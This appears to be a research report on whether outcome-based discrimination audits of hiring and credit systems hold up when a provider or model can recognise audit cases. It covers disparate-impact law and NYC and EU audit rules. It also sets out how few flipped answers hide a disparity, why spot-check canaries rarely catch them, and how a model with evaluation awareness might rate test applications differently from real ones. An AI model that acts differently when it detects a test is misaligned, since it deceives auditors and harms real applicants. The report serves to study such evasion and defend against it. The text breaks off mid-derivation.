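# Can outcome-based discrimination audits survive AI systems that model their auditors?

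## What an outcome-based audit measures, and three ways a system can adapt to it

A discrimination audit checks whether a decision process disadvantages people of a particular race, sex or other legally protected group. The decisions might be about hiring, loans or university admission, and they may come from software, such as a tool that scores résumés or a language model that reads and rates whole applications. An outcome-based audit compares decisions across groups without examining the motives of the people involved or the inner workings of the software. This approach is appealing mostly because motives are hard to prove and language models are hard to interpret, while anyone with the list of decisions can count them.

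The count is informative only if the auditor sees the same decisions that real people get. An employer, a software company or possibly the model itself may be able to identify the test cases, and those cases may then get different decisions.

### Two kinds of discrimination

Disparate treatment is the kind of discrimination most people have in mind. In *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), a case about a trucking company, the U.S. Supreme Court defined it as treating some people less favourably than others because of their race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The plaintiff has to prove a discriminatory motive, though a court can sometimes infer one from the difference in treatment. Here, the court inferred motive partly from the company's workforce figures. Of its 1,828 long-distance drivers, 8 were Black and 5 had Spanish surnames, and the company had hired all 8 Black drivers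 after the litigation began. The government also presented testimony about more than 40 specific incidents.

Disparate impact does not require a discriminatory motive. The Court described it as the effect of practices that look neutral but fall more harshly on one group and cannot be justified by business necessity. A minimum height for a job, for example, excludes more women than men whatever the employer intended. *DOJ and EEOC Shake Up Employment Discrimination Landscape* (2026), from the law firm Hinckley Allen, explains how a claim proceeds. The plaintiff first shows that a particular practice produces unequal results. The employer may answer that the practice is job-related and necessary. The plaintiff can still win by naming an alternative that works equally well with less disparity. An outcome-based audit bears only on the first step. As the Court noted, both theories can apply to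 the same facts, so one table of hiring figures can be evidence for either.

### The arithmetic, and an example with 400 applicants

The basic quantity is the selection rate, the share of a group's applicants whom the system picks. New York City bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year, and the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines the calculation. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate to get the impact ratio. If a tool gives scores instead of yes-or-no answers, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median of the whole sample.

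The four-fifths rule, which comes from federal guidelines of 1978, sets a threshold for the ratio. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) has moved to withdraw those guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Under the wording still on the books in EEOC (2024), enforcement agencies generally regard a rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, and don't regard a rate above four-fifths as such evidence. A ratio of exactly 0.80 is not below the threshold. A smaller gap can still count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers. New York's law uses the ratio but not the threshold, and it attaches no legal duty to a bad result, as Gaebler, Goel and colleagues point out in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*.

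Computer scientists often use the parity gap, which *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) defines as the rate of positive decisions in one group minus the rate in the other. The impact ratio divides these rates instead. The paper's auditor fails a system if its parity gap exceeds a chosen tolerance in either direction.

Suppose a tool screens 200 men and 200 women, and selects 100 of the men and 70 of the women. The selection rates are 0.50 and 0.35, so the parity gap is 0.15 and the impact ratio is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70, which is below the four-fifths threshold of 0.80. If 10 of the 400 results are changed, all of them women's results going from no to yes, the women's rate becomes 80/200 = 0.40, the gap falls to 0.10 and the ratio rises to 0.80. An auditor who applies only the four-fifths rule would then pass the tool.

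No method takes fewer than ten changed answers. Changing men's results from yes to no would take thirteen, and if the number of places is fixed at 170, six women have to replace six men, which takes twelve. Godinot and colleagues give a general lower bound for the parity gap. Each changed answer can shrink the gap by at most 1/n, where n is the size of the smaller group, so reducing the measured gap from d to a tolerance ε takes at least (d − ε) × n changes, rounded up. With d = 0.15, ε = 0.10 and n = 200, the minimum is ten.

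A significance test helps the auditor a little. With the altered figures, the standard test for two proportions gives a z-score of about 2.01, just above the conventional cut-off of 1.96, so the remaining gap still looks unlikely to be chance. Altering an eleventh answer lowers the score to 1.91, which is below the cut-off.

When those few answers differ from the tool's usual behavior, the number of people affected depends on how many it screens outside the audit. If 20,000 women apply in a year and the tool selects 35% of them instead of the 40% the audit showed, it selects 1,000 fewer women.

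Small groups make all of this easier. In the worked example that the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection published with its rule, the tool selected 7 of 17 Native American women, for an impact ratio of 0.789, the only figure in that example under four-fifths. One more selection would have lifted it to about 0.90. (The rule also lets an auditor leave out of the ratios any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as this one does, provided the auditor publishes the group's numbers and a justification.)

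### Where the cases come from

An auditor can work from records of real decisions, from answers to the auditor's own queries, or from correspondence tests. These sources differ in who chooses the cases and how easily the audited side can spot them.

Under New York's rule, an audit by default uses historical data, meaning records an employer collected while using the tool on actual candidates. Nobody designs these cases, because they are the people who applied, but the auditor gets the records from the side being audited. In the rule's example, a vendor collects records from several employers and gives them to the auditor. The federal guidelines also leave record-keeping to the employer, which may keep only a sample when there are many applicants, as long as the sample is large enough and suits the applicant pool. While the tool is running, no application can be identified as an audit case,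 because any of them may end up in the audit. When the records are handed over, the employer or vendor knows exactly which ones will count. To improve the result, they would have to change real decisions, falsify records, or choose which records to include. Changing real decisions would at least get ten women through the screening, but doing so by looking at applicants' sex would conflict with the ban on disparate treatment.

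In a black-box audit, the auditor assembles a set of cases, sends them to the system and sees only the outputs. The auditor controls the audit set, but the provider, the company that builds or runs the system, receives every case in it. Godinot and colleagues write that regulatory audits are "typically declared or easily detected", and that providers can often infer the protected trait from the query and even out the rates across groups. Altering an answer has almost no consequences for the provider, because there is no real applicant behind the case. New York allows such "test data" only when there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit, and requires the published summary to explain how the data was obtained.

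A correspondence test gives the auditor the most control over the cases. IZA World of Labor's *Correspondence testing studies* describes the method as sending employers with vacancies matched pairs of job applications that are identical except for a characteristic that signals group membership, usually the applicant's name. The researcher writes both applications, and the employer is supposed to believe they are real. *Infrequent Identity Signals and Detection Risks in Audit Correspondence Studies* (Balfe, Button and colleagues, 2021) showed that when researchers sent more than one message from an uncommon minority group, the human recipients could realise they were being studied, and the measured discrimination came out too low.

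Gaebler and colleagues applied the method to language models and also computed impact ratios on the same task, so their study shows how differently the two measures behave. They obtained real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district and kept the 801 that had both a résumé and a video interview. GPT-3.5 rated each candidate from 1 to 5. The impact ratios depended on the minimum rating that the researchers counted as selection. With a minimum of 5, Black and Hispanic applicants were selected at higher rates than White applicants. With a minimum of 4, White applicants had the higher rate, and with a minimum of 3 the rates were nearly equal. Many of these estimates were imprecise. Even from a precise ratio, the researchers could not have determined whether the model favoured a group or whether that group's applicants were stronger.

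The researchers made eight versions of every application, one for each combination of four racial groups and two sexes. They swapped in names that strongly signal the group, changed titles and pronouns to match, and replaced the applicant's college with one of three comparable Texas universities. Everything relevant to the job stayed the same within each set of eight, so a consistent difference in ratings has to come from the signals. Across eight models, women generally scored moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher than White ones. The models were of the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generation, so the figures are poor evidence about current systems, though the design is more transferable.

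A tool that deletes names and pronouns before rating anyone would perfectly pass a correspondence test that swaps names. But in the same study, the models could still infer race and sex from what remained, and removing names and pronouns from the real applications left the impact ratios about the same. Information that is permitted in itself but correlated with a protected trait is called a proxy variable. A correspondence test misses the effect of proxies because it holds them fixed, while an impact ratio includes that effect but doesn't separate it from real differences between applicants.

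A model might have been able to tell that these applications were artificial. Gaebler and colleagues sent them directly to the models, so there was no employer to become suspicious, but they had replaced mentions of spouses, children and ethnic background with fixed placeholders, which real applications do not contain. A provider reading its logs could also have noticed eight near-copies of each file. The researchers checked that the models recognized the intended race and sex, usually with more than 90% agreement, but did not check whether the models recognized the applications as artificial. Once an auditor tells the provider about a correspondence test, it is just another set of queries, however well matched the applications are.

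### Three kinds of adaptation

A provider can answer the audit dishonestly. Godinot and colleagues analyse a company that would rather not pay for a better system, so it leaves the deployed one as it is and flips some of the answers it returns to the auditor. Making an unfair system look fair in this way is usually called fairwashing. In the 400-applicant example, the auditor sees 80 of the 200 women selected, but only 70 of the same women would be selected if they applied through the public website. Evidence of fairwashing has to show this difference between the answers given to the auditor and those given to the public. Showing that the company intended the difference requires separate evidence.

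A provider can also tune its system until it scores well, without intending to deceive anyone. Developers adjust language models after their initial training so that they produce "desirable" outputs. Gaebler and colleagues regard this step as key to avoiding overt discrimination, but they warn that it may leave traces of bias that are hard to predict. Choosing among versions can have a similar effect without any adjustment. A tool whose true impact ratio is 0.70 has roughly a one-in-eight chance of reaching 0.80 by luck on a random sample of 200 men and 200 women. A developer with ten such versions, whose results vary independently, has about a three-in-four chance that at least one passes. If the developer ships that one, the auditor and the public get the same system and every answer is honest, but the score overstates the true ratio. Moving the bar from 5 to 3, as in the Texas data, is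 another way to improve the ratio without giving a false answer.

The model itself might also adapt, by detecting features that mark an input as a test, such as a placeholder or an unusually tidy résumé, and producing a different decision than it would for a real applicant. Researchers call the ability to tell tests from real use evaluation awareness. This kind of adaptation also requires that detecting a test change the decision, because a model could detect that an application is artificial and rate it exactly as it would have anyway. Nobody at the company needs to have planned the change or even know of it, and an honest provider could pass on every answer unaltered and still mislead the auditor.

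In this report, a "strategic respondent" is any provider or model whose answers depend on whether it seems to be under audit. The tuned system is not one, since it gives everyone the same answers. Evidence for one of these adaptations is not evidence for another. A proof that ten flipped answers are enough does not show that any company has flipped them, and catching a company doing so would not show whether its model can recognise a test. Similarly, a model's success at labelling test questions in a laboratory does not show that it has changed a hiring decision. The remedies also differ, because fresh cases will expose a lucky score but do little against a provider that knows they come from the auditor. The following sections therefore treat the three adaptations separately.

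## What disparate-impact law and audit rules assume about the system

Disparate-impact liability depends little on whether a system behaves the same way when it is being measured, because a court looks at what happened to the people who actually applied. Audit rules depend on this much more, because they let a sample or a trial run stand in for real applicants. That works only if the company or model treats test cases the same way as real ones.

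### What a court compares

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US statute on job discrimination, forbids employers to discriminate "because of" race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Its original text did not mention disparate impact, but the Supreme Court interpreted it to cover disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power required a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to job performance, and both disproportionately excluded Black workers. The lower courts had found no intentional discrimination, but the Supreme Court still ruled against the company, reasoning that Congress had aimed the Act at the consequences of employment practices, not simply at motives.

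*Griggs* did not settle who has to prove what. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery pointed out that non-white workers held most of the cannery jobs and white workers most of the others. The Court held that this comparison was not enough and that a plaintiff must identify the specific practice causing the disparity. It also left the burden of persuasion on the plaintiff even when the employer claimed a business justification. Congress overrode that last point in the Civil Rights Act of 1991 but kept the requirement to identify a practice, according to *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law. In the three steps outlined earlier, the plaintiff must therefore first show that a particular practice causes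 the disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business ...". If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

The first step has an exception that matters for language models. Under the Act, if a plaintiff shows that the elements of a decision process cannot be separated for analysis, the court may treat the whole process as one practice.

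The screening tool in the earlier example selects 50% of men and 35% of women in ordinary use, but its answers to an auditor put the women's rate at 40%. If a rejected woman sues the employer, her lawyers can obtain the applicant records through court-ordered disclosure and calculate an impact ratio of 0.70. The employer can show the court its audit with a ratio of 0.80, but the audit is only indirect evidence about decisions that the records show directly. None of the three steps depends on the tool having given truthful answers.

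A misleading audit could even help her at the third step. Suppose the provider built a setting for audits that narrows the gap without using anyone's sex, for example by ignoring breaks in employment. If that setting picks equally good staff, it is a less discriminatory alternative that already exists, and an employer who knew about it but didn't use it in hiring would have trouble explaining why.

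The deception makes a lawsuit less likely. A rejected applicant sees only her own rejection, not the overall rates, and she or her lawyer may conclude from a published ratio of 0.80 that there is nothing to find. Some applicants sue regardless, as in *Mobley v. Workday*, a case about a vendor's screening software. But even a legal rule that applies to real decisions depends on somebody noticing them. If regulators and applicants rely on audits for that, the decisions of a tool that fools the audit will often go unchallenged in court.

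### Connecticut v. Teal: a balanced total is not a defence

The Supreme Court dealt with a related manoeuvre in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). A Connecticut state agency chose supervisors through a process that began with a written test. Of 48 Black candidates, 26 passed (54%), and of 259 white candidates, 206 passed (80%), for an impact ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted 11 Black candidates and 35 white candidates, so Black candidates did better over the whole process, with 23% of the original group promoted compared with 13.5% of the white group.

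The state argued that this "bottom line" was a complete defence. The Court rejected this argument by five votes to four. Title VII protects individuals, and a Black candidate eliminated by an unjustified test gains nothing from the promotion of a different Black candidate. The state made its promotions more than a year after the plaintiffs sued and about a month before trial, so it knew that a court would examine the total. The Court did not have to decide whether the lawsuit had influenced the promotions, because the total was no defence either way.

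Justice Powell reasonably objected in dissent that disparate impact is by nature a comparison between groups, so it seems odd to prove a claim with group figures and then refuse to look at the group's final result. He also warned that governments short of money might respond with simple quota hiring.

The 1978 Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule, are less strict than *Teal*. Under the Guidelines, federal agencies usually do not expect an employer to examine each stage separately if the total process shows no adverse impact. This policy covers when agencies will investigate and does not bind a court hearing a private claim.

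*Teal* closely fits automated hiring because software usually does the first screening. If a language model rejects too many women and recruiters then favour women among the remaining applicants, an audit of final hires will show no problem, but the women the model rejected still have a claim. An auditor who wants to measure legal exposure therefore has to measure the model's own decisions at the cut-off the employer uses.

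### Local Law 144: who supplies the data, and when

Under New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection requires a bias audit even if the tool only screens résumés at an early stage and a person makes the final choice. But for tools that produce scores, the required calculation compares the share of each group that scores above the sample's median, whatever cutoff the employer uses. If 52 of 100 men and 48 of 100 women score above the median, the published ratio is 0.92. If the employer then interviews only the top 20, and these are 14 men and 6 women, the ratio of women's to men's interview rates is 0.43.

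The city clearly expected that someone might try to influence the figures. An auditor may not have helped to use, develop or distribute the tool, may not work for the employer or the vendor during the audit, and may not have a financial interest in either. According to Crowell's *NYC Releases FAQs on Automated Employment Decision Law*, an employer also may not guess applicants' race or sex, or infer it with software, to fill gaps in its historical data. These precautions cover the auditor and the demographic labels, but the rule has no comparable safeguard for when the employer or vendor extracts the records, or runs the tool on test cases, and passes the results to the auditor.

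With historical data, the rule relies more on honest record-keeping than on an honest tool. The audit leaves out anyone whose race or sex is unknown, which in the city's worked example was 250 people. If the employer had recorded just one of the ten rejected Native American women as "unknown", the group's selection rate would have been 7 out of 16 instead of 7 out of 17, and the ratio would have risen from 0.789 to 0.84. The summary has to state the number of unknowns, but few readers would question a count of 251.

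Pooling data can hide a disparity at one employer even without misconduct. An audit may combine records from several employers, and each employer that contributed its own data may rely on the result. For example, a tool might select 100 of 200 men and 70 of 200 women at one employer, and 500 of 1,000 men and 480 of 1,000 women at the others. The first employer's ratio of women's to men's selection rates is 0.70, but it can publish the combined ratio of 0.92.

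The assumption of a non-strategic system enters most clearly with test data. The rule defines it simply as any data used in a bias audit that is not historical data, and gives three examples of when an employer may rely on it:

- An employer planning to use a tool for the first time may rely on test data, or on the records of other employers.
- An employment agency whose first audit used test data, and whose six months of records are too few for a statistically significant audit, may rely on test data again.
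- An employer with three years of sufficient records may not.

An employer that hires few people could renew its audit on test data year after year, as long as its own records stay too thin for a statistically significant audit. The city has not set a specific standard for statistical significance, so there is some room to argue about when records are too thin. The rule also does not require that the employer install the same version of the tool that answered the test cases, or that anyone later compare those answers with real decisions. A provider or model that can recognise the test cases could exploit these gaps.

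The rule also assumes that the system stays much the same between audits. An audit is valid for a year, and the rule doesn't require another during that time if the underlying model changes. Even a vendor acting in good faith could replace the model the day after the audit, and the published ratios would stay valid for the rest of the year. The audit is therefore a poor guide to a system that changes often.

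An employer's incentive to cheat on the audit comes mostly from the people who can read the results. In the city's second worked example, a "culture fit" score gives Asian women an impact ratio of 0.33, yet the audit is complete and valid. Ogletree's *New York City Releases New Guidance on Law* reports that city officials confirmed the law doesn't require any specific action in response to the results, although other discrimination laws still apply. Enforcement has also been thin. But the employer must post the ratios on its website, where applicants, journalists and plaintiffs' lawyers can read them. The incentive to cheat would grow if the city attached penalties to the ratios without first securing the data.

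### The EU AI Act relies on the provider's own tests

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes systems used for hiring and for assessing people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Most of the duties fall on the provider, which must examine its training, validation and testing data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination. It must also test the system before putting it on the market, against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance. The Act sets no impact ratio. For hiring and credit systems, the provider also carries out the conformity assessment, the formal check that a product meets the Act's requirements, without an outside body. Before the system is sold, therefore, the company that gains from a favourable result designs, runs and documents the test.

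The Act requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their outputs. Its duties for these systems include no equivalent safeguard against a provider that returns different outputs under test, or a model that does so by itself.

Other provisions make the Act less dependent on the initial test. High-risk systems must log events automatically, and companies must keep the logs for at least six months. Providers must collect and analyse data on how their systems perform after release. Authorities can demand the datasets and, when the provider's documents and ordinary testing have proved insufficient, the source code. A provider that gives authorities false information risks a fine. An authority could compare logs of real decisions with the test results, which is roughly what is needed to expose fairwashing.

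That comparison also requires knowing each applicant's group, and European data protection law restricts the processing of information such as ethnicity. A 2026 amendment widens the legal basis for some processing of personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Group labels help an honest provider find out how its system treats different groups, but a dishonest provider could use them to work out which answers to change.

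The Act's main duties do not yet apply to hiring or credit systems. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (the Digital Omnibus on AI) entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved their starting date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review explains. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the same date. We therefore have no record yet of how authorities use these powers, and can judge the Act as a check on strategic respondents only from its text.

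### Is altering answers by group itself discrimination?

A provider that changes ten women's results from no to yes is using their sex to decide them. Whether this is disparate treatment depends on whether the results are for real applicants.

An employer that changes real hiring decisions by sex or race to improve its ratio before an audit is very likely engaging in disparate treatment. The closest guide is the Supreme Court's decision in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven gave firefighters a promotion exam, white candidates did better than others, and the city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit. The Court held that this was disparate treatment. An employer may take such a race-based step only if it has a strong basis in evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact, and New Haven had none. A bad ratio alone would not give an employer that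 strong basis.

The 1991 Act also specifically bans adjusting scores, using different cut-offs or otherwise altering the results of employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin when selecting or referring applicants. A provider that adds points by group would have little defence against this ban if a court accepted that a model's rating of a résumé counts as an employment-related test.

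Title VII is harder to apply when the cases are artificial. It protects individuals, and the "woman" in a made-up application has not lost or gained a job. The ban on altered scores has the same limit, because a company that sends altered answers to an auditor isn't selecting or referring anyone. Fairwashing on test data alone is probably not disparate treatment, but it may be fraud or a false statement, depending on who receives the result and what the company has promised.

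It would still be useful evidence in a lawsuit by real applicants. A company that evens out its audit answers by group must have been able to identify the groups, and probably knew that its real answers were uneven. But knowledge doesn't amount to intent, because the Supreme Court distinguishes between adopting a policy because it harms a group and adopting it despite knowing that it does. A company that hid a disparity to avoid paying for a better model might fall into the second category, even if its conduct looked bad to a jury.

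Tuning a model before release falls between these cases. Everyone gets the same model, and no one's score changes after the fact. *Ricci* itself allows employers to consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. The Office of Legal Counsel is stricter and treats even a neutral-looking measure as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that view, a developer who chooses a version of a model for its better impact ratio could be breaking the law that the ratio was meant to enforce. *Ricci* is the stronger authority, but the line between designing a fair test and aiming for a number is blurry, and most debiasing of language models falls near it.

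Employers who act on audit results have also lost a legal defense. In June 2026 the EEOC, the federal agency that enforces Title VII, rescinded 1979 guidelines that encouraged voluntary affirmative action in response to adverse impact. Since 6 July, employers can no longer defend themselves by showing that they followed those guidelines in good faith, according to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026). J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026) notes that the Supreme Court decisions permitting some voluntary plans remain in place.

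### The law in December 2026

Congress has not repealed the three-step test. The changes in 2025 and 2026 affect who enforces it, what guidance employers have, and which other statutes contain a similar rule.

In Executive Order 14281, of April 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. He objected that the theory creates a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination from unequal outcomes, and the Justice Department quoted that passage when it announced its own opinion a year later. In December 2025 the department had already moved to remove disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI, the law that covers recipients of federal money.

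The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has amended Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, with effect from 21 July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains that, under the new text, the Act does not authorise disparate-impact claims. Lenders still may not use a neutral-looking criterion as a proxy if they designed or applied it intending to advantage or disadvantage a protected group. State lending laws and the Fair Housing Act may also still impose disparate-impact liability. But if a lender's model finds a proxy for race in spending data and nobody at the lender intended it, the applicant has no remedy under federal credit law as the Bureau now reads it, and the model's impact ratio is relevant only as possible evidence of intent.

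For employment, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded on 9 June 2026 that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional. The opinion would keep disparate impact only as a tool for detecting hidden intent. Under its test, a plaintiff has to show strict causation, while an employer only has to show that its practice is a reasonable way of serving a valid business purpose. The opinion presumes that aptitude tests, SAT scores and background checks are job-related. A plaintiff who proposes an alternative has to prove that it works just as well, taking cost into account, and loses if that is reasonably debatable. Executive agencies follow such opinions, but courts and private plaintiffs are free to disagree.

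The federal government's personnel office has since removed the Uniform Guidelines from its own hiring regulations, effective 31 July (NT Lakis, *OPM removes Uniform Guidelines references from federal hiring regulations*). The EEOC voted to rescind its guidance on arrest and conviction records, which have long been a standard example of a neutral criterion with unequal effects. Its plan to rescind the Uniform Guidelines had reached White House review by October, according to Law360. The EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, but it appears not to have issued one by early December.

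Withdrawing the Guidelines would have a limited effect. Ogletree, reviewing the agenda, notes that the statute contains both the claim and the business-necessity defence, while the Guidelines supplied a method for proving the defence. Employers would lose a recognised way of showing that a test is valid, and private plaintiffs and state agencies could still sue them. The four-fifths threshold would lose the EEOC's backing but might keep that of other federal agencies. Several agencies adopted the Guidelines jointly in 1978, and the EEOC states that its withdrawal would not affect how the others interpret and apply them.

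Two less publicized proposals could do more damage to outcome audits. The EEOC plans to end the duty to keep records that allow analysis of selection procedures by race, sex and ethnicity. In July the EEOC (2026) also proposed to abolish the EEO-1 report, in which larger private employers state the make-up of their workforce. Neither proposal was final as of those notices. Records of real decisions are harder for a strategic respondent to fake afterwards than any other evidence, and without a duty to keep them, some employers may have none by the time anyone asks. Existing records would still be open to disclosure in a lawsuit, and Ogletree warns that employers would still have to preserve evidence for litigation. Abolishing the EEO-1 would also create a drafting problem for New York City, because Local Law 144 defines its racial and sex categories as those that employers must report on that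 form.

Some states are moving the other way. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that have the effect of discriminating against protected groups. New Jersey adopted detailed disparate-impact regulations in December 2025, and New York State added the standard to its Human Rights Law the same month. California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, are the most relevant to strategic systems. In a discrimination case over automated decisions, a court may consider whether the employer tested for bias, the quality, recency and scope of the testing, and what the employer did about the results. Because the other side will attack a weak test, a California employer has a reason to want one that its vendor could not have anticipated.

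### Should unequal results be enough?

The best argument against disparate impact concerns the incentives it gives employers. Nearly every job requirement falls harder on some protected group, and an employer can't find out whether its own does without sorting applicants by race and sex. If it finds a gap, it has to pay for a defence or eliminate the gap. Eliminating it may well be cheaper, since the Office of Legal Counsel counts 34 items that the Uniform Guidelines label essential in documenting just one kind of proof that a test predicts job performance. New Haven eliminated its gap by discarding the results of a promotion exam, which harmed firefighters who had passed. The Office argues that government may not push employers into racial decisions that the Constitution would forbid government to make. The Supreme Court acknowledged the danger in 2015, when it extended disparate impact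 to housing and warned that liability based on statistics alone would raise serious constitutional questions.

The best argument on the other side comes from the facts of *Griggs*, some of which appear in a footnote to the Office's own opinion. Duke Power's jobs were rigidly segregated by race, and the company introduced a new written test requirement on the day Title VII took effect. The trial court still found no intentional discrimination. If a search for motive failed on those facts, it will fail in many less obvious cases, and people excluded by a pointless test lose the job whether or not the employer meant to discriminate. Defenders can also answer the argument about quotas, because the statute doesn't require an employer to close a gap, only to show that the practice behind it is job-related. The statute also separately disclaims any duty to prefer a group because of a statistical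 imbalance.

The incentive argument seems right but incomplete, and the ruling against New Haven in *Ricci* already partly answers it. The Office's claim that a practice need only be "rational, convenient, or helpful" is weaker. Congress wrote "business necessity" into the 1991 Act, put the burden of proving it on the employer, and declared that it was restoring the concept as it stood before *Wards Cove*. Much of the support for the looser reading comes from cases about housing and voting rights. In *Ricci*, the Supreme Court expressly left open the constitutional question for employment, and it has not decided it since.

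For audits, the dispute is mainly about the legal weight of an impact ratio. The traditional reading requires an employer to justify a practice once it is shown to cause a sufficiently unequal ratio, while the Office treats the ratio as one clue to a hidden motive. The pressure that worries the Office also gives employers a reason to leave their real decisions alone and change only what the auditor sees, a response its opinion does not discuss. Narrowing the doctrine would weaken that incentive by making the ratio matter less. It would also leave a gap when a model adapts to audits without anyone at the company having planned it. A hiring model that rated women fairly only when it recognised a test would have unequal effects on real applicants, which is enough to begin a case under *Griggs*, but there might be no human intent for a court to infer.

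## Proofs about auditing a system that knows which cases are the test

Computer scientists have worked out what an auditor can learn when the provider knows exactly which cases are in the audit set and can answer them however it likes. Most of the results are unfavorable to auditors, but some depend heavily on how much the provider knows, and a model adapting by itself usually knows less than a company does.

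### The audit as a game

Godinot and colleagues, whose lower bound on changed answers appeared in the 400-applicant example, treat auditing as a game between an auditor and a provider whose system would fail the audit. The auditor sends an audit set and sees only a yes or no for each case. Both sides know which protected group each case belongs to. The provider also knows what the auditor will calculate, and it can override the system's answer on any case without retraining.

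The verdict depends only on the parity gap in the returned answers, not on how the system treats real applicants, so the provider could pass by inventing every answer. The provider's only reason to falsify fewer answers is that each false one could expose it if the auditor ever learns how the real system treats that person. The smallest number of answers the provider must change to pass is therefore a natural measure of how hard it is to cheat.

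### The minimum number of changes

Under the earlier formula, the minimum number of changed decisions is (d − ε) × n, where d is the true gap, ε the tolerance and n the size of the smaller group. To see why, suppose men have the higher selection rate. Changing a man's yes to a no lowers the men's rate by one divided by the number of men, and changing a woman's no to a yes raises the women's rate by one divided by the number of women. Neither change affects the other group's rate, so a single change shrinks the gap by at most 1/n. Shrinking it by d − ε therefore takes at least (d − ε) × n changes.

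Godinot and colleagues state this as a lower bound, but the provider can nearly always achieve it, because it won't run out of answers to change. If women are the smaller group, the share of women rejected is at least d, which is more than the share that has to change. The same reasoning works for selected men if they are the smaller group. (A tolerance very close to zero is an exception, because a single change might carry the gap past zero and out the other side.)

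The paper's example is an audit set of 400, split evenly between two groups, with a gap 0.01 above the tolerance. Changing two answers (0.01 × 200), or 0.5% of the total, brings the gap down to the tolerance. The screening tool in the earlier example was 0.05 above the tolerance, so its provider had to change ten answers, or 2.5%. Enlarging the audit set doesn't alter these percentages. With 4,000 applicants, the provider of the screening tool would have to change 100 answers, which is still 2.5%.

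Cheating takes fewer changes when one group is small. If the 400 applicants were 360 men and 40 women, with the same selection rates, the provider would need two changes instead of ten, because each woman now moves the women's rate by 2.5 percentage points. Godinot and colleagues found the same pattern in COMPAS, a set of records on criminal defendants that fairness researchers often use. Their model had a parity gap of 0.148 by gender and 0.164 by race. In an audit set of 1,389 defendants, hiding half of the gap would take 20 changes for gender and 39 for race, mostly because the smaller gender group had 264 people and the smaller racial group had 473. In HateDay, a collection of Twitter posts, the smaller language group made up about 8% of an audit set of 18,225, and seven changes would hide half of the 0.008 gap. All of these counts were calculated from the formula, not observed in real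 cases of cheating.

It is hard to catch so few changes with spot checks. Suppose the auditor plants five canaries, cases whose true answers it already knows from elsewhere. If the provider's ten changes fall at random among the 400 cases, there is about a 12% chance that at least one alters a canary. If the provider can spot one canary in five and leave it alone, the chance drops to just under 10%. The auditor can do better by choosing canaries that the provider is likely to alter. If all five are women whom the real system rejects, the chance is about one in three, because the provider has to make its ten changes among only 130 such women.

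### Why the answers alone don't expose the cheating

Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues argue in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* that an auditor can't detect a manipulation that satisfies the metric if the provider's own answers are the only source of information. A provider whose system complies will answer truthfully, and any other provider will look for a set of answers that would pass. If no such set exists for the test cases, every provider fails, including the honest ones, and the audit is useless. If one does exist, the provider returns it, and the auditor concludes from those answers that an unfair system is fair.

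For example, one company might select 100 of 200 men and 80 of 200 women and report this honestly. Another might select only 70 of the women in practice but give the auditor the same list of answers. Because the lists are identical, better statistics can't separate the companies, and any rule that failed the second would also fail the first. More test cases wouldn't help either, because the second company can keep copying the answers an honest company would give.

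This argument holds only if an honest system could have produced the false list. A careless provider might raise the auditor's suspicion by giving opposite answers to two identical applications, or by approving ten women whose files are plainly weaker than those of women it rejected. The argument also no longer applies once the auditor has outside information about the right answers or about how real users fare, which the two-source and private-knowledge protocols discussed later rely on.

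Garcia Bourrée and colleagues also try to calculate how much manipulation it takes to slip past the auditor. Their measure is γ, the share of rejected people in the disadvantaged group whose answer the provider changes to yes. (The definition in their main text has the direction of the change reversed, but the appendix uses it this way.) The threshold they print is:

γ₀ = zσ / (√N × (τ − 1/Y))

Here τ is the required impact ratio of 0.8, Y is the selection rate of the favoured group, N is the number of queries, and zσ/√N is the auditor's margin of error. The formula can't be right, because it gives a negative share of people. Y is a rate, so 1/Y is at least 1, which makes the denominator negative.

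The error is in the appendix, which begins with a correct identity:

audited ratio = true ratio × (1 − γ) + γ/Y

The proof then replaces the true ratio with τ, on the ground that a cheating provider's true ratio is at most τ. But a system with a true ratio of τ would need no manipulation at all, so the resulting condition holds for any γ and tells the auditor nothing. If we instead keep the true ratio, call it r, and ask when the audited ratio reaches τ, we get:

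γ = (τ − r) / (1/Y − r)

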